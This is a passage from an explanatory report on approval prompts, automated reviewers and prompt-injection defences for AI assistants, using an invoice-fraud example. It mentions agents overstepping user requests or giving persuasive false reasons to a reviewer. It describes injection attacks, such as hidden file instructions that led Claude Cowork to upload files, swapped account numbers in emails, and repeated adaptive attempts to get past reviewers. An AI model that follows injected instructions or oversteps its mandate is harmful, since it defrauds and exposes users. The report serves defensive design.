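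Showing this history doesn't always help. When violations depended on a link across several steps, people saw either the plain log or a version arranged around consequences, and approved seven of 30 harmful requests in each case. The sample is small, but there is no evidence that the new layout solved these hardest cases.

An approved plan works best as a limit. The software can refuse or ask about anything outside it, such as the search for a password. It shouldn't treat the plan as consent to details that the plan left open. If the account number for a payment comes from something the assistant read after Ana agreed, the software should show her a new prompt. Payments on the denylist floor need one anyway.

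### Grouping requests

An assistant could also save its requests and show them together, such as in a list of invoices at five o'clock. None of the user studies above tested this, so the case for it rests on reasoning and indirect evidence. Attention recovers between workdays, which suggests that a few sittings with long gaps might be better than a steady stream of cards. Ana could also compare the items, and a payment to an unfamiliar account would stand out more among eleven ordinary ones.

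A list can just as easily make things worse. An "Approve all" button turns twelve decisions into one, and the harmful payment goes through with the rest. Requests that wait longer don't necessarily get more careful treatment. In the study of code reviews, the median time before a reviewer responded rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the number of comments fell. Yu and colleagues think the code was probably waiting in a queue.

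Grouping is therefore safer when the items are alike and the software separates out the exceptions. Eleven payments to accounts Ana has paid before can share a button, but the payment to the new account should have its own card.

### Friction for rare actions

Developers can make a prompt harder to dismiss by changing how it looks or by asking for more than a click. The best evidence is about appearance. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) describes a warning designed to look different each time. In two experiments, one using brain scans and the other mouse tracking, people got used to it much more slowly than to a conventional warning. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that the advantage lasted through a five-day experiment. At the end of the three-week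 phone study, people who saw changing warnings still heeded them at a high rate.

These studies measured whether people paid attention to warnings and followed them. An assistant's card differs from a warning because most of the actions it shows are fine, so the user has to tell good requests from bad ones instead of simply obeying. A new colour might make Ana look at the card, but she would still have to notice that the account number is wrong.

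Extra steps can become habits too. A fingerprint check, like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, confirms that Ana is the person approving, but she can still give her fingerprint without reading the amount. Hossain and colleagues also mention earlier research in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster gave them false confidence, so even a useful aid can lead users to check too little.

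The most informative prompt in Hossain's study took a median of 33.2 seconds. At that rate, 100 prompts a day would take about 55 minutes, and five would take under three. Developers can therefore use such a demanding prompt only rarely. If they required one for every calendar entry, Ana would look for the setting that turns it off.

For a payment to a changed account, the extra step should make Ana consider the change. The card could show the old and new account numbers side by side and have her choose one, instead of showing a "Pay" button. She couldn't finish the payment without seeing that there were two accounts, though she could still choose the wrong one if she believed the email. None of the studies above tested this design.

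## Can a second model approve actions instead?

Ana can't spend half a minute studying a card for every calendar entry, but developers can hand part of that work to an automated reviewer. The best-documented one is used in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 for Team plans, where an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). In August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow.

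### What the reviewer receives

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one check on what Claude reads and another on what it does. The first is a scanner that searches tool results, such as files and web pages, for text that seems intended to take control of the model. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the result before Claude receives it. The suspicious text still reaches Claude, so this check can only make Claude more careful.

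The reviewer then makes a quick decision on only whether to block the action, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it at greater length and makes the final decision. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder don't go through the reviewer. Neither do actions that the user has asked to approve personally, which always bring up a prompt.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic's *Permission modes* adds that it also receives the user's file of lasting instructions, but not Claude's simple lookups. Anthropic removes Claude's messages to the user, because Claude might give a persuasive but false reason for an action, such as that the user had already agreed to it. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a prompt injection would arrive in them.

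When Anthropic also gave the reviewer Claude's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on a test of actions that overstepped the user's request. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant only to sort her mail, and it tries to replace the print shop's account number. A reviewer of this kind should block the change, even without reading the email, because her request doesn't cover supplier records. But if she had written, "Sort my mail and keep my supplier records up to date," the change would fit her request, and the reviewer couldn't detect that the new number came from an unconfirmed email. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation. Cursor's coding tool, by contrast, lets the reviewer open files before it decides, which gives it more facts but also exposes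 it to text that outsiders may have written.

### What counts as the user's permission

The reviewer follows written rules in a fixed order. Some of Anthropic's rules block an action, such as leaking data, whatever the user requests. Others block an action unless the user has specifically asked for it. A general request such as "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite a project's shared history, but an instruction to overwrite the shared history of a named branch does. An approval given in conversation covers one action unless the user makes clear that it should last.

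Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit, even if Claude concludes that the review has happened. But Claude Code doesn't store the limit as a rule, so it can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. If Ana never wants a draft to reach a certain client, she should put that in the settings.

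### What happens after a refusal

The software sends the refusal back to Claude with a reason, and tells it to look for a safer way and not to try to get around the block. After a mistaken refusal, Claude therefore usually has to make one more attempt, but the task continues. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user starts getting approval prompts again. Approving the waiting action turns auto mode back on. If the reviewer fails to produce a usable answer, the software blocks the action.

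Nobody can answer a prompt during an unattended run. At first, Anthropic ended such runs when they reached the limit, which it described as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. According to its current documentation, the action stays blocked while Claude keeps working. That suits a long coding job that runs into one rule that doesn't fit it well. For an assistant with access to Ana's bank correspondence, repeated refusals are a reason to stop the task and notify her.

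### The check in Duet

Claude Duet has a similar check. Help Net Security reports that it assesses whether each action matches the user's intent and runs outside the model doing the task, to protect the check from instructions hidden in web pages. According to The Indian Express, it is the same auto mode classifier that Anthropic uses in Claude and Claude Code.

Anthropic tests Duet on routine tasks, on tasks with injected instructions, and in situations that encourage it to exceed its authority. An outside security firm with access to the source code also examined the service. Neither outlet reports an error rate for Duet. The rates for Claude Code don't apply, because judging whether a deletion will destroy someone's code differs from judging whether a reply commits Ana to a price.

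Background routines make it harder to compare an action with the user's intent. When Duet looks through Ana's accounts overnight, her most recent relevant instruction may be a week old and as vague as "keep an eye on my invoices", which many actions would match.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer can err by blocking a harmless action or allowing a harmful one. The table gives the published rates of both errors for Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic supplied all of them except those from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026).

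| Test set | Published | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Spring 2026 | 0.4% | Not measured |
| 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped | Spring 2026 | Not measured | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Spring 2026 | Not measured | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues: 160 actions that reached the reviewer | April 2026 | 31.9% | 70.3% |
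| Ji and colleagues: all 253 actions that changed something | April 2026 | Not given | 81.0% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | August 2026 | Not given | 7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands also shown to people | August 2026 | Not given | 11% |

The 0.4% means about one needless refusal in 250 harmless actions, which is low enough to make auto mode practical. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those 52 actions came from real work. With so few cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

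In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the reviewer model failed to block a dangerous action, the model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. It made this mistake because the user had asked for something related or had approved a similar action earlier. A broad standing permission fails in much the same way, by extending the user's approval to actions they did not agree to.

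Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests about managing software and servers. Each request made the user's aim clear but did not specify the exact target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk. The reviewer allowed most of the actions that went too far and blocked almost a third of the acceptable ones. The overall miss rate was even higher because 36.8% of the changes were edits inside the project folder, which the reviewer does not check.

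The researchers say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose harder requests. But people often give an assistant vague requests. "Sort out the invoices" leaves open which invoices, and whether sorting them out includes paying them. The exemption for project files could also be risky in a reviewer for email and accounts. Ana's supplier records might look like her own files, and if a developer exempted edits to them, the reviewer wouldn't check the new account number.

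Anthropic has since added rules and moved the reviewer to a newer model by default, so the spring figures may not describe the current version. The improvement after tests by Apollo, a British AI safety company, is better documented. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded and withheld others. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, which caught about half of the attacks in the withheld set that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

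An action can also cause harm even when it matches the user's request exactly. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode, running with a substitute reviewer model, allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One command also overwrote source code, and the other deleted three database tables. The researchers' own system first runs a command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. With that report, the system blocked both commands. An assistant can't send an email on a trial basis, but its software could show a reviewer that an edit to Ana's supplier records would change the account for every later payment.

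### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well auto mode resists prompt injection. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic didn't see beforehand, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would cause an irreversible action, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. They used the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were public on 17 July 2026, and connected both to the same browser tools.

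| Models and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with its automated reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewer works, because the Claude models already resisted nearly every attack without it. Anthropic cautions that the results measure the underlying models more than a complete set of safeguards. The benefit is clearer in the OpenAI figures, where turning on the reviewer cut successful attacks by about two-thirds.

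The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the attacks were new to every model in the comparison. But ten runs of the same scenario provide less evidence than ten different scenarios would, and the testers didn't adapt these attacks to the reviewer. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### Better than a person, or good enough?

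Anthropic says auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. Besides the experiment with planted commands, it cites real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

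Willison (2026) agrees that a reviewer is better than constant prompting, but he objects to relying on it against attackers. Unlike an accident, an attacker can look for the reviewer's weaknesses and try again after each failure. Anthropic's published figures for its model Claude Opus 4.7 support this objection. About 0.1% of single attacks succeeded, but the rate reached 5–6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them. Willison asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Later in August, he reported that a security researcher had got past auto mode, and he concluded that agents exposed to attackers need a sandbox.

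Anthropic can answer that many users switch the prompts off, so the realistic alternative to auto mode is often no review at all. A sandbox also hinders work that requires contact with anything outside it. The company says that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and that the reviewer has to be backed up by hard limits on an agent's access.

Willison's best reply is that a low average miss rate doesn't help the person whose data an attacker takes. He would rather build agents that lack the data or tools to do serious harm. Following this strictly would rule out most of what Ana wants, because her assistant has to read private mail and write to outsiders. She could still follow it in part by not giving payment tools to the routine that reads strangers' emails.

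The evidence supports Anthropic's position on accidents, at least when the second model is compared with people who face prompt after prompt. It doesn't support replacing someone who reads each prompt closely. Anthropic wrote in its engineering article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a user who checks every action carefully. The published tests against attackers are too narrow to justify letting a second model make the final decision about Ana's money.

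### When the user has been deceived

A reviewer that compares actions with the user's request depends on the request being safe. In an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher deceived an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful task, and Claude completed it in 24 of 25 attempts. The exercise predates auto mode, but Anthropic says a reviewer would have had nothing unusual to catch, because the instruction came from the user. *Ajar* (2026) supports this with a separate test, in which auto mode allowed every action the researchers requested in the user's own message.

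Suppose Ana believes the email about the print shop's new bank and writes to her assistant, "They've changed accounts. Update the number and pay the invoice." Both tool calls now match her request exactly. A stricter reading of her intent wouldn't help, because she does intend to pay that account and is mistaken about who owns it.

An approval card might help if it showed that her last six payments had gone to a different account, because she could weigh that fact against the email. She could also dismiss it because she has already made up her mind. Safeguards that don't depend on her beliefs are more reliable. The software could refuse to pay a changed account until someone has confirmed the change through a contact already on file, or it could cap the first payment to that account. In the exercise, Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could read and where it could send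 data would have worked.

### Would two checks catch more than one?

If a reviewer misses some harmful actions and Ana misses others, having both look at everything seems safer. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands and people missed 86.4%. Multiplying the two gives the share that both would miss:

0.11 × 0.864 = 0.095, or 9.5%

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that a command the reviewer misses is no harder for a person to spot than any other. Nobody has shown that they are. If people missed everything the reviewer missed, the combined rate would stay at 11%, and if they caught all of it, the rate would be zero.

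Anthropic's counts suggest that people are somewhat more likely to miss a command that the reviewer model also missed. People stopped about 15% of the commands that the model blocked, but only about 5% of those it let through, which brings the share that both missed to 10.4%.

To get even the 9.5%, Ana would have to check every action the reviewer had passed, which would bring back all the prompts the reviewer was meant to replace. She might also read less closely if she knew a model had already checked the action. A second check adds most when it uses information the first one lacks. For example, Ana may remember that the print shop's owner complained about his bank last month, or know that he never writes in such formal language.

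### Dividing the work

People who rely on auto mode still keep some decisions for themselves. For *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three customers. One at the health company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people, because he doesn't want Claude to communicate with them on his behalf. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each step himself when Claude works on live systems. Anthropic selected these few satisfied customers, but the limits they set are sensible. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

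In Ana's accounts, a reviewer model could decide on its own whether the assistant may file an email, add a private calendar entry or correct a street name, because she can find and reverse a mistake in any of these before anyone else relies on it. The reviewer could also check replies that her standing permission already covers. If it flags a reply to the print shop because it might accept a new price, the assistant should show Ana the draft.

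The assistant should still ask her before making payments, deleting anything permanently, or changing account numbers, passwords, mail forwarding or access to shared documents. It should also ask before sending a first message to someone new or any message that commits her to a price or a deadline. A reviewer can judge whether such an action resembles her request, but if it is wrong, she could lose money or a client before she knows about it.

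The reviewer can still look at these actions before Ana does. If it blocks a payment that has nothing to do with her request, she has one less card to read. If it lets a payment through, the software should show her the usual card without a label such as "Checked by AI", because the label could encourage her to approve the payment without comparing the account numbers.

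## Can someone else's message get an action through?

An outsider can influence what Ana's approval card proposes, even though they can't approve it themselves. When the assistant reads the email about the print shop's new bank account, the email becomes part of the model's input. The model may then propose a payment to the new account, with the explanation "The print shop has updated its bank details, and its invoice is due on Friday." Ana does owe the money and often gives the assistant jobs like this, so the proposal looks like the result of her own instructions, although someone else supplied the account number.

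Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that models sometimes struggle to tell a user's real instructions from commands in an email. An approval prompt should make up for this weakness, but if the same model writes the prompt's explanation, the commands in the email can affect that explanation too.

A public competition tested whether models would follow an outsider's instructions without telling the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the model's final answer hid it from the user, so models followed outsiders' instructions more often than the success rates suggest. Those rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. Gray Swan, the AI security company that organised the competition, reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts, or roughly 3% (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The competition didn't test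 whether a user would have approved the resulting action, but it shows that Ana can't rely on the assistant's explanation for an action it proposes.

### Naming the source of a request

A source label is a line on the card that shows where a request, or a detail in it, came from. Suppose Ana asked the assistant only to sort her mail, and it now proposes to pay the print shop. With source labels, the card could contain these lines:

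| On the card | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The task: "Sort today's mail" | Ana, at 9:02 |
| The amount: €640.00 | Invoice 2211, sent from the print shop's usual address |
| The account number | An email from an address Ana has never written to |
| The proposal to pay today | The assistant, after reading that email |

The labels show Ana that she didn't ask for a payment and that the invoice and the account number came from different senders. Without them, she would have to remember what she had asked for and guess where the account number came from.

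The software should produce these labels itself, because a misled model could give the wrong source. It can record which email each piece of text came from before passing it to the model. When the model writes a tool call, the software can search for the account number in Ana's own messages, in her past payments and in everything the assistant has read. If the number appears only in one email, the card shows that email as the source. This works for account numbers, addresses and links, which the model has to copy exactly.

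The decision to pay is harder to label. A single sentence in one email may have caused it, and no search for matching text will find that sentence. The software can only list what the assistant had read before it proposed the payment, for example "14 emails, three of them from people you have never answered". After a full day's work, that list would cover most of Ana's inbox, and she would learn very little from it.

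Labels that show where text came from can also get lost when one agent summarises the text for another. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a helper's summary more than the original page because the summary seems to come from within its own system. A summary of a stranger's email should therefore still be labelled as coming from a stranger.

None of the user studies tested source labels alone. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. People who also saw the user's original instruction and a log of every step approved fewer harmful requests, but they still approved almost a third of them. The software should therefore act on the labels as well as display them. For example, a standing permission for payments could require that the account number come from Ana or from an earlier payment. A number that came only from an email would then always bring up a card.

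### Reading that nobody requested

Most assistants read without asking permission, and some read even when nobody has given them a task. Duet looks through the connected accounts every few hours, so it can read a sender's email without Ana asking about her mail. When Ana asks about invoices, the assistant reads mainly invoices, but a background routine reads whatever has arrived, including messages from people she has never heard of.

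Ana agreed to some of this when she connected her mailbox, but she couldn't approve messages that nobody had written yet. Anthropic writes that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data." It also says that a connector running on someone else's servers can change after the user has approved it.

Reading does no direct damage, but the assistant can then send out what it has read through an action that Ana already allows. Anthropic describes a case in Claude Cowork. The product's sandbox allowed connections only to listed internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs in order to run. Instructions hidden in a file led Claude to upload the user's other files to a stranger's account on that service. The software let the files through because the address was on the list, and it didn't check whose account would receive them. Anthropic fixed this by accepting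 only requests that carry the credentials of the user's own session.

The company concluded that an entry on an allowlist is a "capability grant", meaning it permits everything a program can do at that address. Ana's standing permission for replies to the print shop has the same weakness. The software can check the recipient and reject attachments and long numbers, but a reply in ordinary words could still mention what another printer charges her or that she is short of money this month. Someone who had taken over the shop's mailbox could ask about either, and the assistant could answer without showing Ana an approval card.

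Limiting what the assistant reads for this job protects her better than checking each reply. A routine that answers delivery questions needs only her calendar and the conversation with the print shop. If it can't open her accounts or her other mail, it can't reveal prices or debts.

Developers also have to check whether tools that seem read-only can send data. A web search passes the search terms to another company, and opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site. If the software treats these tools as read-only, an assistant without permission to send messages may still be able to leak information.

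Reviewing the assistant's activity afterwards is a poor substitute for these limits. Anthropic points out that once hidden instructions have led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore scans tool output before the model receives it.

### Abilities to keep apart

In June 2025, Simon Willison described the "lethal trifecta", three abilities that are dangerous in combination. An agent can leak a user's data if it has access to private data, reads content that outsiders can influence, and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

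Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published that October, widens the idea. It lists these abilities:

- processing input that the user has no reason to trust
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing something or communicating externally

An unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three in one session, meaning a period when the same text stays in the model's context. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval.

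Meta's rule covers a risk to Ana that Willison's does not. Suppose her assistant could read her mail and edit her supplier records but could not send anything. This setup would satisfy Willison's rule because no data could leave. The assistant could still save a fraudster's account number in the records, and her accounting program would later pay that account. Meta's rule applies because the assistant can change the records.

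Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected that an agent may do harm without access to private data if it reads untrusted text and can make changes. A member of Meta's team replied that access to any system that matters counts as the second ability. Meta also changed its description of the permitted pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

An assistant that follows either rule loses a lot. Without untrusted input, Ana's assistant could work on her own documents and calendar but couldn't read an enquiry from a new client. Without private data, it could research printers on the web but couldn't check whether she was free on Thursday. An email assistant can't easily give up just one of these, because an inbox contains both private data and strangers' messages. If it gave up the ability to act instead, it could still read everything, prepare drafts and point out overdue invoices, but Ana would have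 to send each reply and make each payment herself.

OpenAI chose roughly this restriction for the research that Dots do unprompted. For work that has to end in an action, Meta's rule allows supervision instead, which again relies on approval prompts that some people don't read. Starting a new session doesn't always solve the problem either, because the assistant's memory can carry over an outsider's text.

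Even so, the rules help developers decide where supervision is needed. Ana needs an approval prompt when the assistant has read a stranger's email, can open her accounts and is about to change something, but not when it formats a document she wrote. Developers can identify these cases from the assistant's tools and what it has read, without having to recognise an attack.

### How often outsiders succeed: ClawSafety

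*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks succeed against an assistant with all three abilities. Its 120 scenarios involved invented jobs in software, finance, healthcare, law and IT operations. Each gave OpenClaw a realistic set of files, emails and web pages, and a conversation of up to 64 turns. Harmful content reached the assistant through a skill file (instructions for doing a task), an email from a trusted sender, or a web page. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant completed the harmful action.

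The researchers ran each scenario three times per model and used the majority result. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on OpenClaw.

| Model | Email | Web pages | Skill files | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 72.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 82.5% | 67.5% |
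| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |

Every model was most vulnerable to skill files and least vulnerable to web pages. Across all 2,520 runs, including some with other software around the model, the average attack success rates were 69.4% for skill files, 60.5% for email and 38.4% for web pages. A skill file is supposed to contain instructions, so a model has little basis for rejecting the ones in it. Adding a skill file is therefore a decision about trust, much like installing a program.

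The surrounding software may also matter. Sonnet 4.6 failed in 40.0% of scenarios on OpenClaw, 45.8% on NemoClaw and 48.6% on Nanobot, though with so few scenarios, these differences could be due to chance. NemoClaw is a version of OpenClaw with a sandbox, and these results show no sign that the sandbox helped. A sandbox can limit where data goes, but it can't check whether an account number in a draft is correct.

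The type of harm made a large difference. Sonnet 4.6 never passed on passwords or other credentials and never carried out a destructive action, but it leaked other data in 65% of the relevant scenarios. It changed a file or setting, or replaced a legitimate destination with the attacker's, in 30–35% of the relevant ones, compared with 55–70% for the other models. The email about the print shop's bank details is meant to replace a destination in this way.

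These percentages don't predict how many hostile emails would succeed against Ana. Wei and colleagues refined the attacks against leading models, and developers have since released newer models. The tested assistant also worked without anyone approving its actions, and a draft containing the attacker's details could count as a successful attack. A card might have stopped some of those drafts from going out. The results are more relevant to a broad standing permission, which would let the action run without a card.

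Willison (2026) describes a test with a much better result. People sent emails to an OpenClaw assistant to make it reveal a stored secret, and after about 6,000 attempts nobody had succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules that it must not reveal credentials in response to an email. Willison takes this as a sign that the developers' training is making such attacks much harder. The two results are compatible, because the attackers were trying to get a credential, which Sonnet 4.6 also protected in every ClawSafety scenario. Neither result suggests that a model would be as careful about changing a supplier's account number, which looks like ordinary office work.

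### Newer models and repeated attempts

Developers now publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. An attack success rate means little unless the report also says how many attempts the attacker was allowed, because an outsider can send Ana more than one email.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, February 2026, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
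| Gray Swan's benchmark, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| The same benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| The same benchmark | Meta's Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% within 15 |
| The same benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% within 15 |

VentureBeat reported the February results from Anthropic's system card. With safeguards on, the success rate of prompt injection attacks at the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July figures, also from Anthropic. The fall from 17.8% in February to 0.2% in July reflects a different test as well as better models, because the February test had the model operate a computer through its screen.

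If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 0.2% would give about 3% after 15 attempts, close to the reported 2.0%. The same calculation makes success almost certain after 200 attempts at 17.8%, yet the reported figure is 78.6%. Every attempt probably failed in some scenarios, while an early one succeeded in others. Ana therefore can't tell from a single average rate whether her own setup is one of the weak ones.

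Safeguards outside the model lowered the rates further. In a separate test of web browsing with 129 scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time with the model alone and never with auto mode on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Someone who runs the same model in other software can't count on the zero rate, because it was measured with the model and its safeguards together.

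Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI gave its model that score in October for resisting instructions in outside content. At that rate, about three attacks in 100 would succeed. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI publishes a single robustness score, while Anthropic separates its results by setting, so readers can't compare the two companies' numbers. A high score may also mean that the test is too easy. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

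Independent measurements avoid part of this problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests models as they come out and keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. In December, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest injection rates, 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

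The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to people who install OpenClaw and pick one themselves. None of these tests measured Duet or Dots as complete products with their approval cards. Even a 2% success rate within 15 attempts would be too high for a standing permission that could empty Ana's business account, because an attacker can easily send 15 emails.

### Who is answering?

An approval prompt protects Ana only if she answers it herself, so the assistant must not be able to answer it, directly or through an account it can use. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) argue in *I-HITL*, a paper from Cornell Tech and Yale, that approval protects the user only if it comes through a channel the agent can't reach or forge.

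This is easiest with a card in the assistant's own app, provided the assistant can't use the app as Ana. Duet's card works this way because it is outside the model. Answering by text or chat is more convenient for someone away from her desk, but the software has to verify more before it can accept the answer.

OpenAI began letting some US subscribers text their Dots in October 2026, by iMessage or RCS, the messaging standard on Android phones. Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) reports the company's promise that nobody except the user can text a Dot, which keeps strangers from giving it orders, and that the Dot can't text anyone else, which keeps it from texting Ana's clients through this feature. OpenAI says it tested the feature's security extensively. The article describes texts that assign tasks and report progress, but doesn't mention approving purchases by text.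 If OpenAI adds approvals, it will have to make sure that a Dot with access to the user's computer can't send texts from the user's account there.

A text reply can also be ambiguous. Suppose the assistant asks Ana whether to send a quote and, a minute later, whether to pay the print shop. She writes "yes", meaning the first question, but a model interpreting her answer could approve the payment by mistake. OpenClaw can forward approval prompts to a chat, where the user types a command that identifies the request and allows it once, allows it always or denies it. The software can match that command to a single stored tool call. Typing a command is less natural than writing "yes", so a button on each request would be easier.

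In a group chat, people other than the owner can answer an approval request. If Ana's assistant posts its request in a channel she shares with two clients, the software must check which account each answer came from and ignore any that isn't hers. OpenClaw lets the owner name the approvers on some chat services. The request may also reveal an account number or another client's name to the group. A private message keeps those details from the group, but if the assistant can post in that chat under Ana's name, it could still approve its own request, because the chat service couldn't distinguish its messages from hers. The developers then have to send the prompts somewhere the assistant can't access.

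A biometric check, like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, is stronger evidence that a particular person gave the answer. 1Password, a password manager, has a similar step when Claude needs to sign in to a website. The user approves the request in 1Password's desktop app, which fills in the login without showing Claude the password. Travis Media's *Is 1Password for Claude Safe?* says that Mac users normally approve with a fingerprint, that every sign-in needs a new approval, and that Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills it in. But Ana's fingerprint would approve only the sign-in to her accounting program, and each payment the assistant made there would still need its own card.

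| Where the answer comes from | What the software has to establish | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Card in the assistant's app | Ana is signed in, and the assistant can't operate the app | Ana approves without reading |
| Private text or chat message | The message came from Ana and refers to one particular request | The assistant can write from the same account, or a short message leaves out the details |
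| Group chat | The answer came from Ana's account and nobody else's | Other members see the request |
| Biometric check | Ana's face or finger matches the one stored on her device | Ana confirms a payment she has misunderstood |

For payments, the best combination is a full card in the app followed by a biometric check. Text messages are good for telling Ana that a card is waiting. She could also use them to answer low-stakes questions, such as whether to accept a Thursday delivery.

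### Imitation requests

An outsider can also pretend to be the assistant. Anthropic warns that attackers could imitate the form where Duet users enter their passwords. Help Net Security reports that real password requests appear only in the Claude app or on claude.ai, and only during a sign-in the user has started. A password request sent by email or text, or shown on any other website, is fraudulent even if it uses Duet's name.

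A fake approval card is less directly dangerous than a fake password form. If Ana presses "Approve" on a fake card in an email, her answer goes to whoever made the card, not to Duet's software. A fake form gives the attacker her password. Both rely on Ana being used to answering such requests wherever they appear, so an assistant that sends prompts by email, text and chat makes fakes more believable. If real cards appear in only one place, she can ignore any that appear elsewhere. A notification should therefore ask her to open the app herself, without linking to a sign-in page.

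### The new account number arrives overnight

Suppose the email about the bank details arrives at 11 p.m. Besides the new account number, it contains instructions for the assistant to update Ana's records and pay the open invoice. A background routine reads the email while she is asleep.

The model may recognise the order as a prompt injection and ignore it. An automated reviewer may also block the payment because Ana didn't ask for it. Both defences are less likely to help if the sender leaves out the order and just announces the new account, since the email then contains only a false statement.

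Separating the assistant's abilities works in either case. If the overnight routine can read mail but has no tool for editing supplier records or making payments, it can't change the number, however it interprets the message. In the morning it can only tell Ana that the print shop seems to have a new bank. If she has given it those tools and a broad standing permission, the edit goes through unless changes to payment details are on the denylist floor.

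If changes to the print shop's account details always need her approval, she finds an approval card in the app at breakfast. The card and a fingerprint check prevent the assistant from approving the change for her, but they don't help if she believes the email. A text asking "Update the print shop's details?" would be worse, because she could agree without seeing any account number. The source label gives her a reason to hesitate, since it shows that the number came from an address she has never written to. The label would help less if the email had come from the shop's real mailbox.

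If she calls the print shop on its usual number and the owner knows nothing about a new bank, she refuses the change and the payment. Her refusal stops those two tool calls but doesn't remove the false account number from any notes the assistant made overnight.

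## What does the assistant's memory change?

Such notes are part of the assistant's memory, the information it stores and brings into later tasks. Memory is one of three things that can outlast a message, and the software should treat each differently.

| What lasts | Example | Who should be able to create it | What it should affect |
|---|---|---|---|
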